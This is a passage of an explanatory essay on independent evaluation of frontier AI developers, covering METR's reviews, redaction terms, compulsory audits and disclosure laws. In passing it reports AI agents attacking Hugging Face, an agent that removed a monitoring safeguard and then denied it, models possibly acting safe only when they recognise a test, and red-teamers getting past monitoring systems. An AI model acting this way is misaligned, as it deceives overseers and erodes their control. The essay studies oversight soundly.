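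Incidents also led Anthropic to be more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company was acknowledging growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI. When Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk that summer, it cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not METR's criticisms. It is hard to say how much of a report's general shift towards caution was due to outside review. The specific corrections are much easier to trace, because METR recorded what it asked and what Anthropic did next.

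METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk every time. This would be unsurprising if none of the models was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it means the reviews have not tested how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a release. The company could rewrite an argument or admit to a missing survey answer with few consequences. The dispute over the threshold is a harder test because crossing the threshold brings obligations.

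### Do developers fix what outsiders find?

A more candid report does not make a model safer. Anthropic could correct every sentence about its survey without changing Opus 4.6 or how its staff use it.

METR also asked for practical changes. In March 2026 it recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the usage of its programming tool, Claude Code, up from 10%, and have several different models check its training environments in case a single model missed something important. After the pilot review, METR found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce training pressure on the chain of thought in future models, though such plans are weaker evidence than changes METR could have checked.

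In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) tallied companies' public responses to outside evaluations. Their study, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. In these reports, the researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

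Many findings did not call for a response, because a test may show that a model is safe or may not concern any particular company. Casper and colleagues therefore narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no qualifying company response to 154 of the 179, or 86.0%.

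To qualify, a response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Neither a statement that the company takes safety seriously nor a correction to a risk report would count.

Suppose a university team publishes a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the developer adds a filter and announces that it did so because of the team's work, that would count as outside scrutiny making it more open. It would not count if the developer added the same filter but mentioned only "safety improvements" in its release notes, or told the team privately and published nothing, although users would be equally protected in all three cases.

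A developer might not give credit because its own staff found the problem first, or because a new round of training fixed it along with many others. The company may also fear that a public account would help attackers or critics.

The 86% figure therefore doesn't measure how many problems companies ignored. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, but the published figure would be the same as if they had fixed none.

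Other features of the sample may make companies look less responsive than they are. A developer had much less time to respond to a report from August 2026 than to one from 2023. If an outside tester reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before release, the tester may never publish an adverse finding. But a company can also announce a safeguard that doesn't work, so some of the 25 documented responses may not have made anyone safer.

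The study is better evidence about openness, because the companies left the public without a documented answer to most of the serious findings, whether they fixed the problems quietly or not at all. A hospital choosing a model can read that testers got round the model's safeguards last year, but it can't tell whether they still could. The company usually knows, and could tell the public in a sentence or two without detailing the fix.

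Casper and colleagues found documented effects on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest borrowing from industries such as food, drugs and finance, which have formal procedures for how companies respond to a finding and for verifying the fix.

### When auditors named the companies

An older case gives more direct evidence that outside testing can change products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They named the companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and showed that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

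Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, a little over a year after the original measurements, and published the results in 2019 in *Actionable Auditing*. They used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
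| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved greatly and now did better than the two companies that nobody had named. Raji and Buolamwini ran the programs again instead of relying on company announcements, so they would have detected fixes the companies hadn't announced, which the Belfer study could not count.

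The comparison is incomplete because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might also have fallen. If Amazon's error rate had been 51% that year, it would have fallen by as much as Microsoft's without Amazon being named in the first audit. The companies in that audit were also not chosen at random, and may have been quicker to improve their products anyway. They knew what kind of photograph the auditors had used, so they could have improved more on similar faces than on faces in general.

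The flaw was also relatively easy to fix. The companies had a precise measure of it and could work on it by training their programs on more varied faces. Fixing it made the product more attractive to customers. Developers of large AI models don't have such a clear remedy when an outsider warns that a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test. Public pressure will probably work better on flaws that a company knows how to fix and that anyone can retest.

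### The missing comparison group

Testing whether outside review makes risk reports more candid would require comparing them with similar reports that had no outside review. METR's before-and-after comparisons can't rule out that Anthropic would have made some of the changes anyway, a weakness they share with comparisons of medical papers before and after peer review. Anthropic's own staff were reviewing the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report at the same time as METR and could have found some of the same problems. Anthropic also volunteered for the reviews, so its response may not be typical of other developers.

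A developer could make the comparison fairer by drafting every section of a report and then choosing at random which ones to send to an outside reviewer. Independent graders could compare the first and final drafts without knowing which sections the reviewer had seen. A single report has too few sections for a reliable answer, so several developers would need to do this over several years.

The Belfer study doesn't show how often developers publicly respond to equally serious flaws that their own staff discover. If they also leave 86% of those without a documented response, they are reticent about flaws in general rather than ignoring outsiders in particular. Only the developers have the internal records needed to check this.

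Evaluators could test the effect of public pressure. They would report every flaw to its developer as usual, because it would be wrong to withhold a dangerous one for an experiment. For a random half, they would also announce a date on which they would retest the flaw and publish the result. If this doubled the share of findings with a documented response from 14% to 28%, the evaluators would need about 130 findings in each group, or 260 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Casper and colleagues found only 179 in three and a half years. The evaluators could also quietly retest the other half on the same date to learn how many flaws companies had fixed without telling anyone.

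## How independent are the outside evaluators?

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic decided what METR could read and had no obligation to invite it again. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it isn't paid. In many other industries, the company being audited also pays the auditor, and a team of economists has tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

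### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India.

In 1996 the state's high court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times, measure air and water pollution and send the results to the regulator. On paper, the regulator can ban an auditor for a false report and can fine or close a plant that breaks the rules, but in practice plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting measurements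 they had never made.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in that half. The auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

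Checking even one reading in five is a serious threat to an auditor who invents data. If the colleges pick readings independently, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance that somebody will repeat at least one.

In the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than a very low figure. The new system cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. It also made the plants cleaner. When the researchers took their own measurements about six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. If the readings follow a bell curve, an average plant in that group was cleaner than about 58% of plants under the usual system. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its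 harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings in one system with its readings in the other. The same firms reported more truthfully when they had less to gain from pleasing the plant, so the new system didn't work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

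Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but they explain why one change might fail without the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work, whatever the checks find. If someone else assigns the auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, auditors will skimp on it. And if nobody checks their work, auditors who earn a higher fee can still take bribes. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

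### What carries over to AI

AI companies usually choose their own outside evaluators, as the companies in Gujarat chose their auditors. The experiment there suggests that this arrangement can distort the reports of people who would behave well under other rules, so an evaluator's good character isn't enough reassurance.

Other parts of the reform would be harder to copy. A college can measure the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar figure, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has hidden goals, and two careful evaluators may honestly disagree. Paying them to match each other's conclusions could reward them for guessing what the other will write. Random assignment also requires a pool of evaluators who can all do the job. Gujarat had several dozen certified firms, but only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and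 some of those specialise in one danger, such as biological weapons.

The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish them once it had accurate readings. AI evaluators mostly report to the developer and the public, and the Belfer Center study found that developers often give no public response. Better reports alone may therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

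Repeating a random sample of the work is the easiest part to adapt. A second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the first one's tests, or read the same internal records before seeing the first one's conclusions. This would be useful even if the two reached different conclusions from the same records, because readers would learn how much depended on judgement.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

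Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It does not seem short of money, since METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Companies give METR a significant quantity of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hinder its work somewhat. Losing access to unreleased models and internal records would hinder it more, because donations couldn't buy that access from anyone else. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

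Several companies took part in a pilot assessment of their risks for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. But it acknowledges that its need for strong relationships with companies affected the pilot's design and some of METR's judgements. For instance, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. It also gave companies a "silent exit" option. If, as the name suggests, a company could drop out without an announcement, readers could not distinguish it from one that never took part.

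Evaluators had even less to rely on a few years earlier. GPT-4's outside testers, who later became METR, wrote that they would need to test the final version of the model and train it further themselves before they could reliably judge its dangers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats that statement and describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots without the formal arrangements and access commitments METR wanted.

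Other evaluators are businesses. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. This requirement covers ownership and money, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

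### Negotiations over the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as recently as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

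The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but could make staff reluctant to tell an evaluator anything their employer wouldn't like. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make evaluators more dependent on a single company and prevent them from comparing what they saw there with practice elsewhere.

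Leaks are a real danger. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions. Staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and keep a separate secret copy of the code for each evaluation.

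Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

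Neither reply contradicts the whole story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting one over the full text, but a company can still undermine a finding if it can remove the evidence for it. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much this matters depends on what counts as confidential. One person with experience of such dealings said the information companies want to protect often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

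METR investigated with Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported that the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record.

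OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood, who also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the comments led them to remove nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that, while drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk that it would deter developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident.

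This is much less serious than inventing a pollution reading. Some of OpenAI's comments probably corrected mistakes or confusing passages, and later investigations will depend on companies agreeing to them. But emphasis and tone affect how seriously readers take a finding, and outsiders can't compare the published wording with the draft. METR handled this better in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, where it listed the objections it had dropped. In their own reports, evaluators could likewise list the substantive changes a developer asked for and say which they accepted.

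### Anthropic's three tiers

Evaluators had begun to set out their own conditions. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

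Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* summarises. The company is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | Who decides what it publishes | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio |
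| Second | More internal information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public | None |
| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much as in the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up any right to veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

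These terms satisfy much of what METR proposed, but those in the first tier are weaker. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish the review. Anthropic will then decide whether to trust it with the next one, and will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This gives SecureBio good reason to be agreeable. Anthropic may reasonably want to know that a new partner understands its systems and keeps secrets, but it could set the conditions for moving up a tier in advance and exclude its opinion of the findings from them.

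Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is apt for access, but a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the comparison because of the difference in scale. He pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff, with decades of examined practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, though he still preferred the arrangement to none.

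### The redacted assessment of November 2026

Three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published its assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR also did the assessment under different terms.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. METR took no payment, and afterwards it sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

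uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's explanation of the terms in German. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it to a significant degree. It was under these terms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

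Readers can still examine some of the remaining evidence. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also described informal polls in which employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. It considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

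Readers are less able to judge what will happen next. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would seriously slow Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. But its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles. A second opinion would have helped most in this part of the report, because another expert might have spotted an obstacle that METR missed.

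Redactions had mattered much less a year earlier. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR employee Lucas Sato explained that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None had affected the conclusions. A reader who doubted METR's judgement could still examine most of the argument. In November 2026, METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together.

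The right to disclose redactions still made a difference. If the contract had forbidden METR to mention them, readers would have taken the shortened report for the whole case. Instead, METR included a table showing which key evidence the redactions allowed it to discuss and which they did not. Anthropic also couldn't suppress unwelcome conclusions, and METR published one when it wrote that the company's public risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. But disclosures of redactions may be incomplete. METR wrote of its earlier pilot with several companies that the public version omitted some supporting details without any explicit note.

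McCandlish redacted parts of his post, which ETV Bharat reprinted, because the information was commercially sensitive and he worried about showing others how to go faster. He called redacting it a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The worry about helping rivals is serious, since some of them may be careless. But withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, especially as it was planning to sell shares to the public that same month, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular passage was withheld for safety or profit. Either reason would justify not publishing the evidence, but wouldn't explain why only METR should check it. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute that had promised secrecy, and let it publish a short statement on whether it agreed.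 Rivals would learn very little from that statement, and METR's work would be checked, as the engineering colleges checked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

The embedded team's terms may prove better than those for the November report. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that report, but it says it can remove only narrowly defined kinds of information from the embedded team's reports. It will become clear how narrow these kinds are in practice when the team wants to publish something that is both important to its conclusion and valuable to a competitor.

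### Access, evidence and assurance

OpenAI took a different approach to embedding evaluators when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it considers necessary for that evaluator's assessment, such as versions of a model saved during training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

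Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward the models for subverting people's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion.

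Under a further condition, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against reporting one person's misunderstanding as a finding, but it also means that something embarrassing an employee reports may not become public unless documents support it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

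An evaluator with broad access, like METR's team at Anthropic, can follow up a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract. An evaluator with a list of claims to test may miss that problem, but readers will know exactly what it examined and can notice if a claim goes unanswered. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by reporting on an agreed list of claims and keeping the right to investigate and publish anything else it finds.

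METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of testing one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A fixed schedule makes it harder for a company to invite evaluators only when it expects good news. Reporting on several companies together also makes it easier to see which ones withheld more, as long as none can drop out unnoticed.

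Readers can't tell from any of these arrangements how sure the evaluator is. Financial auditors address this with levels of assurance. They give "reasonable" assurance that the accounts are right after a full audit but only "limited" assurance after a lighter review, and they word their statements accordingly. AI evaluators have no such shared scale. METR's lightweight check of one section of Anthropic's August risk report and its weeks of work with internal data on another were both called a "review".

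Anthropic's tiers do not fill this gap, because they rank how much evaluators can see, not how much they checked. A more useful scale would rate each conclusion separately. At the lowest level, the evaluator has only the company's word. At the next two, it has read records chosen by the company, then records it chose itself. At the highest, it has run its own test. An evaluator with an office and a company laptop may still have only the company's word for some of its conclusions.

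Krell raised a similar objection to embedding. He argued that six people with employee-level access also get an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time trying to keep up. Documents they never read may appear to have been cleared. If 10 out of 10,000 internal incident reports describe a serious problem, a team that reads 300 at random has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of them, even if it is allowed to open all 10,000. Good search tools would help, and so would a tip from an employee, which is why private interviews matter so much. The team should also state how many of the reports it read and how it chose them.

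Evaluators can sometimes learn more by attacking a system than by reading about it. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new weaknesses in three weeks. A working attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the attacker left many documents unread. It also gives the developer a specific problem to fix, and the evaluator can repeat the attack a few months later.

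## Do disclosure laws and compulsory audits change the incentives?

AI developers give METR and Apollo inside access voluntarily, on negotiated terms. A law can force a developer to publish information and accept checks. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most powerful AI models, and the European Union (EU) began enforcing its own rules in August 2026.

### What developers must disclose

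California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble SB 53, through *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, now *Public Act 0538*, which adds a compulsory audit.

The California and New York laws apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or intend to. The main duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, which can be a system card.

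The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers can comply with it by following its Code of Practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the relevant part of the Code and covers the most advanced models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
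| What developers disclose | A framework; for each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit report | A framework and risk reports, sent to the EU's AI Office |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety, if they describe and justify the redaction | The same | The same, including in the audit report | The AI Office must protect confidential information |
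| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The same | The same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to formal requests |
| Who checks | The Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | An independent auditor, a state agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
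| When it applies | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

California and New York both cut their maximum penalties by 90%. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of models used inside the company confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

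### Banning a false statement and requiring a full one

If a law only bans false statements, a developer can obey it by saying nothing. A law that requires full disclosure removes that option, but lawmakers then have to define "full", and someone has to find out what the developer left out.

The hypothetical developer published its model's 40% score and hid the rerun that crossed the danger threshold. The published statement was true, so a ban on false statements alone would not cover it. The three states also ban materially misleading statements, and hiding the rerun could well break that rule. But the developer could argue that it honestly and reasonably considered the rerun unreliable, and the Attorney General would first have to learn that the rerun existed.

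The states also require large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results. This is only part of a full statement, because developers do not have to list the limitations they know of, describe their elicitation or give the uncertainty in a score. A developer might also argue that an informal rerun does not belong in the summary because its framework did not call for it.

A developer that never tried the rerun has nothing to summarise, so it still has an incentive not to test. The states weaken that incentive a little by allowing fines for a large developer that does not follow its own framework. If the framework promises a second round of testing with better elicitation, skipping that round is a violation. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

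New York's original RAISE Act may have banned misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. The National Law Review describes it that way, but the text that replaced it does not mention omissions. The EU goes further than the states in one respect, since it can fine a developer for giving the AI Office an incomplete answer. This applies only to questions the Office asks, and the public may never see the answers.

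Good-faith exceptions protect people who make honest mistakes, but they make borderline statements hard to punish. For example, METR criticised Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but the statement matched the company's best estimate. Anthropic could argue that its wording was reasonable, and a court might well agree.

One objection is that a ban on misleading statements will make companies say less. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company's safest course is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of this risk in their reports for new models, but they can avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, where executives have sometimes been frank about it. The objection is therefore most plausible for voluntary disclosures.

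### Which incidents count?

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California gives them 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California and New York define an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as model theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

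OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so SB 53, though in force, probably did not require the company to report it. The October incident, in which an agent removed a monitoring safeguard and then denied it, comes closer to the law's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company has an obvious incentive to decide that it did not.

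Even when an incident is reported, the public may learn little about it. The states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a developer to tell the government the truth, and officials can act on what they learn. But a customer choosing between two models won't find out which one was involved in an incident.

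### A compulsory audit and a voluntary one

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material it reasonably needs. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

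Illinois auditors will check whether a company has substantially complied with the act, not whether its model is safe, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework exactly. But the auditor must also check compliance with the act's ban on misleading statements, and a thorough auditor could compare a published summary with the test records behind it. This would expose the hidden rerun if the developer had kept a record of it and the auditor asked for it. The Attorney General and the state agency may see only a redacted copy of the audit report, so they will depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

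By contrast, the EU's Code requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). These evaluators test the model itself, so they may find a danger that the developer missed, but they are less likely to discover what the developer's staff already knew.

The White House announced a third kind of arrangement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding",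 according to NDTV Profit.

A large developer that skips the audit Illinois requires will risk a fine of up to $1 million, but skipping the accord's audit will risk only criticism. Still, a company that falsely claimed to have put the accord's promised controls in place might break California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### What happened when medical trials had to report

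Medicine has a longer record of compulsory disclosure. A 2007 US law requires the organisations responsible for many drug and medical device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. This requirement goes beyond registering a plan, and it applies whether or not the treatment worked.

Few trials complied with the law at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that, among trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and probably fell under the law, only about 13% had reported results within a year of ending. The government then issued a more detailed rule, which took effect in January 2017.

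*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report results, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 2,686 (64%) had reported at all. That was far better than the earlier figure, though the two studies identified the trials they covered in different ways. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. Industry sponsors complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few.

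DeVito and colleagues thought the poor compliance probably reflected a lack of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but only if they had still not complied 30 days after a formal notice. The FDA sent its first such notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and does not appear to have collected a fine in the next few years. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reviewed 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that the results of about half were reported late or not at all. The institutes had continued to fund some of the researchers responsible.

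The record suggests that a clear duty can increase disclosure even when nobody pays a fine, but that many people ignore it once they see that violations go unpunished. The large AI companies will probably publish the required documents, as large drug companies mostly did, since a missing report is easy to notice. Omissions within the documents are harder to catch. A computer can check whether a trial posted its results by the deadline, but not whether a system card leaves out a test that only the developer's staff know about.

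### Are the fines large enough, and has anyone paid one?

The American fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a model. In the earlier invented example, admitting a flaw that delayed a release cost $510 million and hiding it cost at most $100 million, so a fine of $1 million or $3 million still leaves hiding it much cheaper. The state would need to prove about 410 separate $1 million violations to make the two costs equal.

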